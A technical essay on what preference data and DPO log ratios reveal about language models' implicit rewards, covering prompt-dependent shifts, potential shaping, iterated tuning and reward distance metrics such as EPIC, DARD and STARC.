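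An ambiguity in the data doesn't matter for a given use if all the reward functions that fit the data equally well lead to the same result in that use (the relation in Definition 2.2). Suppose the use is finding the best policy under the KL penalty with β = 1. Rewards of 0.693, 0 and 0 lead to a policy that answers A two-thirds of the time, and so do rewards of 5.693, 5 and 5. Rewards of 1.386, 0 and 0 lead to one that answers A 80% of the time. Noisy choices are therefore enough here, because they leave open only a constant added to every reward, but error-free choices are not, since they determine only the ranking.

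Errors in the choices help because their frequency shows the sizes of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, while error-free choices show only the order. Skalse and colleagues warn that inferring the gaps this way relies heavily on the exact form of the noise.

Many of their results involve potential shaping (Definition 2.5), a way of changing rewards that Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. One chooses a number $\Phi(s)$ for every state, with zero for states where the episode is over, and adds

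$$\gamma\, \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel except at the start, so the total changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state (Lemma B.1). The museum example in the previous section contained a case of this with $\gamma = 1$, where moving 0.3 of reward from the second word to "Not" left the best policy unchanged.

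Potential shaping is "$k$-initial" if $\Phi$ has the same value $k$ in every starting state. The table shows what some kinds of data leave open:

| What we observe | What it leaves open | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of any parts of episodes | Only the rewards of impossible steps | 3.8 |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | $k$-initial potential shaping; rewards of steps that no episode reaches | 3.9 |
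| Error-free comparisons of any parts of episodes | Impossible steps and at least the scale; in some environments, any change that keeps the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero | 3.10 |
| Error-free comparisons of whole episodes | At least $k$-initial potential shaping, the scale and unreached steps | 3.11 |
| Error-free choices between gambles over whole episodes | $k$-initial potential shaping, the scale and unreached steps | 3.12 |
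| The best policy under an entropy bonus | Any potential shaping; how reward is spread over the possible next states | 3.3 |
| An optimal policy without a bonus, which takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | 3.2 |

In Theorem 3.9, labellers also compare episodes that begin in different states, so only one constant $k$ remains undetermined. Theorem 3.8 removes this constant too, because it allows comparisons with an empty episode, whose total reward is zero by definition. Labellers for language models compare only responses to the same prompt, so $\Phi$ can take a different value at each starting prompt, which gives the prompt-dependent shift again.

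Theorem 3.3 covers policies that maximise reward plus an entropy bonus, which rewards them for spreading their probability widely. The KL penalty is a small variation on this. Since $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, the penalised objective equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta\, H(\pi),$$

where $H$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log \pi$. This is the entropy-regularised problem with an adjusted reward. The adjustment is the same for every candidate reward function, so if we know β and the reference model, the KL-penalised policy leaves the same things open as the policy in Theorem 3.3.

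When a reward depends on the user's reply, it matters how the reward varies across the possible replies, which are the next states. Suppose half of all users thank the assistant after some response and half complain. A reward of 1 in both cases has the same average as a reward of 2 for thanks and 0 for a complaint, so we cannot tell from the policy which is right. If 80% of users say thanks after deployment, the averages become 1 and 1.6. Theorem 4.2 generalises this by showing that wherever the new environment behaves differently from the old one, such data are consistent with any average reward. The problem disappears if the reward depends only on the prompt and the response.

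### When the shift matters: a two-turn conversation

For a single prompt and a single response, adding the shift $c(x)$ to every reward doesn't change the best policy, because it multiplies each product $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ and their sum by the same factor. It also doesn't change the ranking of any set of responses to that prompt.

In a conversation, though, the model's response affects what the user writes next, and so affects the next prompt. Similarly, when an agent runs commands, each command's output becomes part of the next prompt. A shift can then make one future look better than another.

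Suppose a user asks for help with a broken script. The model can ask which error appears or guess at a fix, and both responses have reward 0. If it asks, the user pastes the error, and the model can reply with a correct fix (reward ln 3, about 1.099) or a vague answer (reward 0). If it guesses, the user writes that the script still fails, and both possible replies have reward 0. The reference model gives each option probability 1/2 at every turn, and β and γ are both 1.

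We can find the best policy by working backwards. The average of $e^r$ over the reference model's two replies is (3 + 1)/2 = 2 after the question and 1 after the guess, so the best policy asks twice as often as it guesses.

Adding ln 4 (1.386) to the rewards of both replies after the guess would not change the choices of labellers who compare replies to the same prompt. But it would raise the average of $e^r$ after the guess to 4, so the best policy would guess twice as often as it asks.

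| Reward function | Ask | Guess | Replies after asking | Replies after guessing | How often the best policy asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1.099, 0 | 0, 0 | 2/3 |
| Shifted after the guess | 0 | 0 | 1.099, 0 | 1.386, 1.386 | 1/3 |
| Shifted, with compensation | 0 | −1.386 | 1.099, 0 | 1.386, 1.386 | 2/3 |
| Log ratios after single-turn tuning | 0 | 0 | 0.405, −0.693 | 0, 0 | 1/2 |

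The compensated rewards restore the original policy by subtracting the 1.386 from the reward for the guess. This is potential shaping, with $\Phi = -1.386$ in the state after the guess and zero everywhere else. Shifting the rewards at a later prompt leaves the policy unchanged if the rewards of the responses that lead to that prompt offset the shift.

Same-prompt comparisons do not allow this compensation. If labellers judge the first response on its own reward, they choose asking over guessing 50% of the time under the original rewards and 80% of the time under the compensated ones, so their choices rule out the compensated version but not the harmful shift.

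The last row shows the result for implicit rewards when a developer tunes the model on each turn separately. The model's log ratios give every prompt the same future value, zero, so they leave out the advantage of reaching the prompt where a good fix is possible. The best policy for their sum therefore asks only half the time.

Labellers may look ahead and prefer the question because it will lead to a better fix. Single-turn tuning can then find the right policy, but adding up the rewards of both turns would count the fix twice. Comparing whole conversations avoids this problem. Under the original rewards, labellers would have a 75% chance of preferring asking and then fixing to either conversation that starts with a guess. Under the shifted rewards, the chance would be only 43%. But labellers would have to read whole conversations, which for agents can run to hundreds of steps.

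### When no reward function fits

All of this assumes that some reward function lies behind the choices. If we know the choice probabilities, we can easily check whether one exists by converting them to log odds and adding these up around each closed loop in the comparison graph. Bradley–Terry scores exist if and only if every such sum is zero (Xing, Proposition 1).

In an example adapted from Xing, labellers choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. No Bradley–Terry model matches these rates exactly, because the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A (0.4, 2.0 and −0.4) add up to 2.0 instead of zero. A developer can still fit the model. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives A a score of 0.98, B 1.11 and C 0, which ranks B above A even though A wins a majority against both of the others.

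Xing attributes such numbers to uneven attention. The true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but labellers easily see that B is better than C and have trouble seeing what is good about A. On this account, A is the best response and the fit is wrong.

Pooling people with different tastes can produce the same numbers. Suppose 60% of labellers rank the responses A, B, C, 28% rank them B, C, A, and 12% rank them C, B, A. Every labeller is attentive and consistent, but A is the favourite of 60% and the last choice of 40%. Whether B is the better answer, as a compromise, depends on how to weigh people's preferences, and the fitting procedure determines this without anyone having decided it.

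At the best fit, the model predicts as many wins for each response as it actually had. If labellers compare all pairs equally often, the model therefore ranks responses by their average win rate, which is 60% for A, 64% for B and 26% for C. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that Bradley–Terry reward learning follows it when the data omit something that influences the labellers' choices, such as who they are.

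The result also depends on which pairs are compared. If the dataset had no comparisons between B and C, the model would fit the remaining data perfectly and place A 0.4 above both B and C.

Several reward functions could be fitted instead, one for each type of labeller, but Fang and colleagues report that such mixtures are not identifiable in general. Mixtures of two types are identifiable apart from exceptional cases, but the proof requires at least five items with comparisons between every pair. Most preference datasets have only two responses per prompt, so the comparisons within a prompt cannot form a loop and cannot reveal the problem.

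Xing found that the misfit was real but small in the data where he could test for it, 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models. Loops accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log odds. In simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true, loops accounted for 2.5% on average, and at most 3.5% in 95% of them. The best set of scores lost only about 0.003 bits of information per vote. These votes rank whole models and pool many prompts and voters, so they are weak evidence of how well a reward function fits the responses to a single prompt.

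### Fixing the shift, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is an anchor, a response whose reward is defined as zero. Wu and colleagues show that a badly chosen anchor makes the other scores more uncertain, and recommend making the scores sum to zero instead. For language models, this corresponds to centring, or subtracting the average reward for a prompt's responses from each of their rewards.

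Centring makes rewards independent of the shift, but it does not recover the true shift. It treats the average response to every prompt as equally good, which is false if the model that wrote the responses is better at some prompts than others. A fixed anchor such as "I can't help with that" has the same problem, since refusing to share a soup recipe is much worse than refusing to explain how to make a nerve agent. The result also depends on the source of the reference responses. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six responses from one small model instead of twelve from two, the responses the reward models picked were another 0.03 to 0.09 points less helpful.

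Absolute ratings provide information about the shift. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on groups of four rated responses per prompt, with and without a loss term that pulls the average score for each prompt towards the average human rating. With a 1.7-billion-parameter network, the term raised the average rating of the picked responses by 0.118 points on unseen prompts.

The network without the term was slightly better at ranking responses to the same prompt (76.1% of pairs correct against 75.3%), so a developer who relied on the usual benchmarks would have chosen the wrong one for this job. The drawback is that someone has to collect the ratings, and one person may give a 3 where another would give a 2, so a shift learned from ratings reflects such differences.

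The third option is to have labellers compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues argue that the usual restriction to one prompt has no theoretical justification. Their Theorem 11 shows that cross-prompt labels should be at least as accurate on average as same-prompt labels, because the gaps between responses tend to be larger and larger gaps are easier to see. This assumes, among other things, that labellers can judge a gap of a given size equally well whether or not the prompts match, which I doubt. Labellers may just pick the prompt they prefer when faced with a question as strange as whether a sonnet is a better response to its prompt than a tax calculation is to another.

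Connecting 1,000 prompts in a single graph takes at least 999 comparisons across prompts, and with so few, errors would add up along chains of comparisons.

Someone who has only two finished versions of a model and their reference model cannot use any of these remedies. The shift in an implicit reward comes from the requirement that probabilities add up to one, and the labels affect it only through the reward gaps they determine. Comparisons between versions therefore have to rely on quantities that no shift changes, such as the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt.

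## When do two versions have exactly the same implicit reward?

If a developer tunes two versions from the same reference model with the same β, and their implicit rewards differ by at most a prompt-dependent shift, then that shift must be zero and the versions give every response the same probability. Two explicit reward models, by contrast, can differ by a nonzero shift of this kind.

### Why the shift has to be zero

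Take two versions, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and assume that for every response $y$ to a prompt $x$

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + c(x).$$

The reference probability appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by β and taking exponentials leaves

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = e^{c(x)/\beta}\, \pi_1(y \mid x),$$

so $\pi_2$ multiplies every probability in $\pi_1$ by the same factor. Each version's probabilities add up to one, and summing both sides over all responses gives $1 = e^{c(x)/\beta}$. Hence $c(x)$ is zero and the two policies are identical. The argument needs a reference model that gives every response some probability, and one positive β for both versions.

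Rafailov and colleagues prove the same result in terms of rewards. They group reward functions that differ only by a shift, and show that each group has exactly one member that a policy's log ratio can equal. For that member, the products $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{r/\beta}$ add up to one. In the running example, where A has a reward of ln 2, B and C have a reward of 0 and β is 1, this member assigns 0.288 to A and −0.405 to each of B and C. These are the log ratios of the tuned policy (0.667, 0.2 and 0.133) to the reference model (0.5, 0.3 and 0.2). That tuned policy is version 1 in what follows.

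A policy does not determine a unique reward, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing the best policy. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, when rewards depend only on the state and the action, any two rewards with the same best policy differ only by potential shaping. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), observing agents with different discount rates, or in environments that respond differently, can determine the reward up to a constant. One policy is not enough for this, so two identical versions could have been trained on different rewards.

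The equality also has to hold for every response, but in practice people can only check a sample. For example, an earlier section used a policy with probabilities 0.5, 0.15 and 0.35 for A, B and C to show what happens when no labeller compares C with anything. Its log ratios for A and B are 0 and −0.693, both 0.288 below those of version 1. Someone who scored only A and B would see only a constant shift, even though C's probability rose from 0.133 to 0.35.

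A nonzero shift on a sample is evidence that something has changed outside the sample. Here $e^{-0.288}$ is 0.75, and the policy gives A and B together 75% of the probability that version 1 gives them (0.65 against 0.867). Centring the rewards on the sample would remove this evidence.

Exact equality is therefore too strict to be a very useful test of whether an objective has changed. It only tests whether the two versions assign the same probability to every response, and almost any further training would change some of those probabilities, even training on the same objective.

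### The same reward at a different strength

One can relax the test by allowing a difference of scale as well. There is a good reason to do this, since both β and the labellers' error rate affect the scale. Suppose the implicit reward of version 2 is $k$ times that of version 1, plus a shift. The same steps as before then give

$$\pi_2(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-k}\; \pi_1(y \mid x)^{k}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)^{1-k}\; \pi_1(y' \mid x)^{k}}.$$

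Each $k$ gives exactly one such policy, and as $k$ varies, these policies form a single line through the reference model and version 1. Tuning doubled the odds of A over B in version 1, so the odds under the policy at $k$ are $2^k$ times those under the reference model.

| $k$ | Position on the line | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Version 1's preferences reversed | 0.333 | 0.400 | 0.267 |
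| 0 | Reference model | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | Halfway | 0.586 | 0.249 | 0.166 |
| 1 | Version 1 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 |
| 2 | Twice as strong | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.080 |
| 10 | Ten times as strong | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Perfect training on the original reward with a penalty of β/k would also produce the policy at $k$, which is why the proof above needed the same β for both versions. Two versions tuned on the same reward with different penalties can have equal implicit rewards, each computed with its own β, and still behave differently.

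*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this line to try out penalties without retraining. The method runs the reference model and one tuned model side by side. Before each token, it adds $k$ times the tuned model's raw scores for the vocabulary to $1-k$ times the reference model's and converts the result into probabilities. This is only an approximation, because the method blends scores token by token and the formula above applies to whole responses.

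In the museum example, where A is "Not Mondays", B is "Not sure" and C is "Probably open", the exact policy at $k = 2$ gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.8, 0.12 and 0.08. The token-by-token blend gives 0.794, 0.119 and 0.086.

Liu and colleagues also retrained models at other penalties and compared them with the blends. In a toy summarisation task that rewarded summaries of a certain length, the blended and retrained models earned similar rewards. On Reddit posts, they tried values of $k$ from 0.5 to 10 and had a large language model judge summaries of 1,000 test posts. The win rates of the blended and retrained models mostly agreed, even where $k$ was above 1. This is decent evidence that changing the penalty moves a real model roughly along the line, but it doesn't prove that the model stays on it, because two models can have the same win rate and still give individual responses quite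 different probabilities.

Models whose implicit rewards are the same up to scale can behave very differently. Liu and colleagues asked blends of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, how to make a fake credit card. At $k = 0$, the model gave a set of steps. At $k = 1/6$, it refused to condone crime but gave a general overview anyway. At $k = 1$, it warned against the idea, and at $k = 10$, it warned in increasingly broken English. All four have the same implicit reward up to scale, but a safety team would want to know which one it was deploying.

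### Comparing versions without the reference model

The cancellation in the proof is useful in its own right. Subtracting the implicit reward of version 1 from that of version 2 gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}.$$

The right-hand side is, up to a shift, the relative implicit reward, which is the implicit reward of version 2 with version 1 as its reference model. One can compute it without having the original reference model or knowing which model it was.

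*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) states the formula for any pair of models "under mild conditions" and applies it to models from different developers, neither of which was the starting point for the other. (In the paper's formula for the tuned policy, β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of β in the DPO convention.) The formula can be this general because every policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, as an earlier section explains. The relative implicit reward of two unrelated models therefore describes how they differ, whether or not anyone ever trained a model on it.

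For a sequence of versions, relative implicit rewards add up. With a single β the factor can be left out, and

$$\log \frac{\pi_N}{\pi_0} = \log \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} + \log \frac{\pi_2}{\pi_1} + \dots + \log \frac{\pi_N}{\pi_{N-1}}$$

holds for any sequence whatever, because every intermediate version cancels. If each stage also started from the latest version, used it as the reference model and reached the optimum for its own reward $r_t$ and penalty $\beta_t$, then

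$$\pi_N(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r_1(x,y)}{\beta_1} + \dots + \frac{r_N(x,y)}{\beta_N}\Big),$$

where ∝ means "equal after dividing by the sum over all responses". The rewards add only after each has been divided by its own β.

Suppose the first stage gives A a reward of ln 2 with β = 1, and the second gives B a reward of ln 2 with β = 0.5. A's odds against C double and B's quadruple, so the final policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.417, 0.5 and 0.083. Adding the rewards without dividing by β would have raised A's and B's odds by the same factor. Someone who has only the three models can work out $r_t/\beta_t$ for each stage, but cannot tell whether a higher ratio comes from a larger reward or a weaker penalty.

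Versions of this result have been known in reinforcement learning for some time. *Improved Regret Bound and Experience Replay in Regularized Policy Iteration* (2021) builds on the POLITEX algorithm, which at each step chooses the policy that maximises its latest estimate of how good each action is, minus a KL penalty for leaving the current policy. The resulting policy depends on all the past estimates together, so the paper's method approximates their average directly.

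For DPO, *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) derives the sum stage by stage, with a single β, for models that answer questions about images. Training goes from easy preference pairs to hard ones, and the latest version becomes the new reference model after each stage. The reference model is replaced because a preferred response may be extremely unlikely under the original one. Its log ratio then becomes very large during training, the DPO loss flattens out, and the pair stops having any effect.

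A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the formula predicts that training from hard to easy should produce the same final model as training from easy to hard. In the paper's experiment, the two orders gave different results. A measure of how often the model described objects that were not in the picture improved steadily in the easy-to-hard order, but in the hard-to-easy order it got worse with each stage, from 10.0 to 11.3 to 12.3. The identity for log ratios necessarily still holds for these models, but the assumption that each stage adds only the reward in its own data fails.

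### Four changes to the example

The example shows how easy it is to misread log ratios, even when training is perfect. The table gives log ratios without a factor of β, and every row except the last uses the original reference model.

| What happened | A | B | C | Log ratio of A | of B | of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.288 | −0.405 | −0.405 |
| (a) B's reward also becomes ln 2 | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.105 | 0.105 | −0.588 |
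| (b) Version 1's reward, β = 0.5 | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.470 | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| (c) Version 1's reward, trained on twice | 0.800 | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.470 | −0.916 | −0.916 |
| (d) Version 1, with reference 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.133 | 0.511 | −0.693 | −0.405 |

**(a) Another response improves.** The labellers' reward for A is unchanged, but A's log ratio falls from 0.288 to 0.105 because B's reward has risen and B takes probability from both of the others. Anyone who tracked only A would conclude that the new version gives A a lower reward.

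The gap between A and C is still 0.693, so comparing gaps avoids this mistake. But it can't show which reward moved, because raising B by 0.693 has exactly the same effect as lowering A and C by 0.693 each. No amount of data on the two policies can distinguish these changes.

**(b) The penalty is weaker.** The reward is the same as in version 1, but every gap between log ratios doubles. Multiplying the log ratios by the new β (0.5) brings the gap between A and B back to 0.693. Using version 1's β instead would make the reward look twice as large.

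**(c) The same objective again.** The developer trains version 1 again on the same reward, this time with version 1 as the reference model, and with β = 1 both times. A's odds double again, and the policy is identical to the one in (b). The relative implicit reward of the second update has a gap of 0.693 between A and B, just like the first. Measured from the original reference model, the gap is 1.386, so the training objective appears to have doubled even though it hasn't changed.

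After $N$ updates, A's probability is $2^N/(2^N+1)$, which is 0.889 after three updates, 0.970 after five and 0.999 after ten. Ten updates at β = 1 have the same effect as one update at β = 0.1.

**(d) A different reference model.** Version 1 is the same here, and only the model in the denominator has changed. B and C had equal log ratios before, but now B is 0.288 below C. The error for each response equals the log ratio between the two reference models, so it varies across responses instead of shifting them all equally. It can be as large and irregular as the difference between the reference models.

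This error cancels when one subtracts the log ratios of two versions computed with the same wrong reference, but not when one tests whether the two versions lie on the same line. Against the original reference model, the policy in (b) has gaps exactly twice those of version 1. Against the other reference, its gap between A and B is 1.58 times that of version 1 and its gap between A and C is 1.76 times, so the objective would seem to have changed in kind as well as in strength. This matters whenever the true reference model is unavailable and someone substitutes another model.

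### The same reward per update, or the same direction overall?

Cases (b) and (c) produce identical policies from different training histories, so one cannot tell from the final models which history is right. One needs to know whether the developer tuned each version from a fixed starting model or from the previous version. Training on an unchanged reward gives the same policy every time if the starting model is fixed, and an increasingly extreme policy if each version starts from the previous one.

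*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that, when each round uses the latest policy as its reference, every round that changes the policy moves it closer to the optimal policy for the reward. In the example, the optimal policy always answers A, and the KL divergence from it to the current policy is 0.693 at the start, 0.405 after one update and 0.223 after two. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (Xiong, Shi and colleagues, 2024) draws the same distinction for models that solve maths problems with a code interpreter. Updating the reference model each round in effect optimises the reward with no penalty, while a fixed reference keeps the penalty in force.

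This can be an advantage if the reward is reliable, as it may be when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. If the reward is noisy, the noise accumulates too. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) warns that a version distorted by noisy preferences becomes the next reference model and passes its bias on to the next objective. In the sum above, the error from an early stage remains unless a later stage happens to cancel it.

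Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, come close to testing the two histories directly. They used DPO to give a small Qwen 3 model a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. Then they trained it for several more cycles, with the latest version's outputs as the preferred responses and the initial model's outputs as the rejected ones. The trait reliably grew when each cycle continued from the latest version, which also served as the reference model, and in some runs it became extreme. The trait mostly did not grow when each cycle restarted from the initial model. The exception was when a constant learning rate was combined with a large dataset, and even then the growth stopped after the second cycle.

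The match with case (c) is loose, since the preference data change from cycle to cycle. If the preferred responses all come from one model and the rejected ones from another, the Bradley–Terry reward that fits them is the log ratio of the two models. With perfect training, continuing from the latest version would then multiply the total log ratio by $1 + 1/\beta$ in each cycle, and restarting would multiply it by $1/\beta$. At β = 1 the trait would double each cycle with continued training and stay constant with restarts, which is much like what Roe and colleagues saw. But at β = 0.1, which they also used, it should grow about tenfold per cycle either way. It mostly did not grow nearly that much in the restarted runs, so real training probably stops well short of the optimum.

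There are therefore two reasonable definitions of an unchanged objective. The first is the same reward per update, meaning that each version's implicit reward relative to its predecessor is the same up to a shift. The second is the same cumulative direction, meaning that the versions all lie on one line from a fixed reference model.

These criteria can give opposite answers. Suppose the first update gives A a reward of ln 2, and the second and third each give B a reward of ln 2, with β = 1 throughout. The last two updates have the same reward, so nothing has changed by the per-update criterion. But the third update changes the policy's probabilities from 0.556, 0.333 and 0.111 to 0.417, 0.5 and 0.083. Relative to the original model, tuning favours A and B equally after the second update, but favours B more than A after the third. To keep the cumulative direction, the third update would have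 had to reward A and B equally, unlike the second.

The criteria can also conflict with only two versions. If version 2 is the policy at $k = 0.5$, it still favours A more than the reference model does, so the cumulative direction is the same as version 1's. But the second update undid half of the first, so version 2's implicit reward relative to version 1 is 0.347 lower for A than for B.

The per-update criterion suits someone who wants to know what the latest round of training did, and it requires only two consecutive versions. It depends on what counts as an update. In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), training replaces the reference model whenever the policy has drifted too far from it, so one published update may contain several updates in this sense. The cumulative criterion suits someone who wants to know the total effect of training.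 It requires the original reference model; without it, the problem in case (d) arises.

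## How can the difference between two implicit rewards be measured?

The implicit rewards of two real model versions almost never match exactly, even up to scale, so one needs a measure of how far apart they are. A correlation is largely adequate, because it is unaffected by differences of scale and, if one first centres the rewards for each prompt, by prompt-dependent shifts.

### The procedure

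1. Fix one reference model for both versions, preferably the model from which the developer tuned them.
2. Choose the prompts, ideally from the use that matters, such as customer support.
3. Sample several responses to each prompt from a stated source, for instance the reference model.
4. Compute the log ratio of every response under both versions.
5. Centre each version's log ratios within each prompt, using the average over the sampled responses.
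6. Rescale. Divide each version's centred values by their root mean square, using one factor per version for all prompts together.
7. For each response, multiply the two versions' values, then average the products. The result is the correlation ρ.

Some people report the Pearson distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, instead of the correlation ρ. It is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for perfectly anticorrelated ones.

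In the running example, version 1's reward is ln 2 for A and zero for B and C. Version 2's reward is ln 2 for both A and B and zero for C. With perfect training, β = 1 and equal weight on the three responses, the steps look like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, log ratio | 0.288 | −0.405 | −0.405 |
| Version 1, centred | 0.462 | −0.231 | −0.231 |
| Version 1, rescaled | 1.414 | −0.707 | −0.707 |
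| Version 2, log ratio | 0.105 | 0.105 | −0.588 |
| Version 2, centred | 0.231 | 0.231 | −0.462 |
| Version 2, rescaled | 0.707 | 0.707 | −1.414 |
| Product of the rescaled values | 1.0 | −0.5 | 1.0 |

The average product is 0.5, so the correlation is 0.5, and the Pearson distance happens to be 0.5 as well.

The choice of reference model affects the comparison because its log probability enters both log ratios. If the reference is unrelated to either version, and the three models' log probabilities for the responses to a prompt are independent with equal variance, this shared term alone will give the two log ratios a correlation of 0.5.

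Without the centring, the correlation can be badly wrong. Suppose two prompts each have the three responses and rewards above. If both reward functions add 10 points to every response to the second prompt, the correlation over all six responses is 0.998. If only one of them does, it is 0.03. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that, in general, such shifts can make the share of a reward's variance that lies between prompts anything from zero to almost one, without changing any comparison within a prompt.

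Rescaling is common practice with explicit reward models because their scales are arbitrary. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that multiplying all rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$. But using a separate factor for every prompt would hide real differences, such as if version 2 had moved twice as far as version 1 on medical prompts and no further on others. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) also points out that rescaling the reward for one prompt changes the balance between reward and KL penalty on that prompt, unless β changes with it. It is therefore best to report each version's overall factor alongside the correlation.

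### EPIC, DARD and STARC

Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied this problem mainly for robots and games, where they usually evaluate a learned reward by training a policy on it and observing what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) argue in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that this can miss serious errors. If a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy still chooses A. The error appears only when A becomes unavailable and the policy chooses C.

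Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares the reward functions directly. It first puts each into a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The capital letters are random states and actions, which EPIC draws independently. The formula subtracts the average reward available in the current state, adds the discounted average available in the next state, and corrects by a constant. These averages cancel any potential shaping, which is a change to the reward that moves credit between steps without changing the best policy. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two standard forms over a chosen distribution of steps, called the coverage distribution, which removes differences in scale.

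For a prompt with a single response, nothing follows the response, so $\gamma$ is effectively zero. Two of the three averages vanish, and with $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the response the formula becomes

$$C(R)(x,y) = R(x,y) - \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,A)\big],$$

which is centring. EPIC strictly draws $A$ from the same distribution in every state, which for language models would mean averaging in soup recipes as answers to coding questions. Sampling responses that suit the prompt works just as well here, because a shift $c(x)$ cancels whatever distribution the average uses.

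Gleave and colleagues prove a bound on regret, the reward one loses by following the policy that is best for the other reward function. Under reward $R_A$, the loss from using the best policy for $R_B$ is at most

$$16\,K\,\|R_A\|_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B).$$

$\|R_A\|_2$ measures the overall size of the reward. $K$ measures coverage. For every step, $K$ times the coverage probability must be at least the probability that either best policy takes that step. The bound holds even if the environment changes.

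EPIC's random pairing of states can make it unreliable when the reward is a neural network, because some pairs are impossible transitions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Training includes no such transitions, so the network's rewards for them are arbitrary, but EPIC still includes them in its average. The paper's Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws next states from a model of the environment. In two simulated tasks, DARD predicted the performance of trained policies much better than EPIC did. The paper does not prove a regret bound for DARD.

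Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise both methods. One objection to EPIC is that its bound depends on the size of the reward and not on how much policies can differ in it, and the size can be huge when the difference is tiny. They define a family of distances, STAndardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics, with three steps: standardise, divide by a norm, and measure. The standard form removes potential shaping and also ignores how reward is spread over possible next states, as long as the average stays the same. One such form is

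$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total future reward that a fixed policy $\pi$ expects from state $s$. For a single response, $V^{\pi}(x)$ is the average reward of $\pi$'s responses to the prompt, so this too reduces to centring. With the reference model as $\pi$, it is exactly what step 5 does with the reference model's samples.

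| Distance | Where the averages come from | What it ignores | What its paper proves about regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Next states drawn at random | Potential shaping, positive scale | An upper bound for best policies, in any environment |
| DARD | Next states from a model of the environment | Potential shaping, positive scale | Nothing |
| STARC | The environment's own next states | The same, and the spread of reward over next states | Upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, in one environment |

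The lower bound rules out pairs of rewards that are far apart by the metric even though swapping one for the other causes little regret. Gleave and colleagues explain that EPIC has no such bound because, in an environment where actions make no difference, every policy gets the same return, so regret is zero however much the rewards differ. STARC avoids this by fixing the environment.

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC metric. STARC was better, but not by a huge margin, and these environments are very different from language.

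### What carries over to language models

For single responses, invariance to shifts and scale carries over completely, and so does the triangle inequality, as long as every comparison uses the same prompts and responses. The distance between versions 1 and 3 then can't exceed the distance from 1 to 2 plus the distance from 2 to 3.

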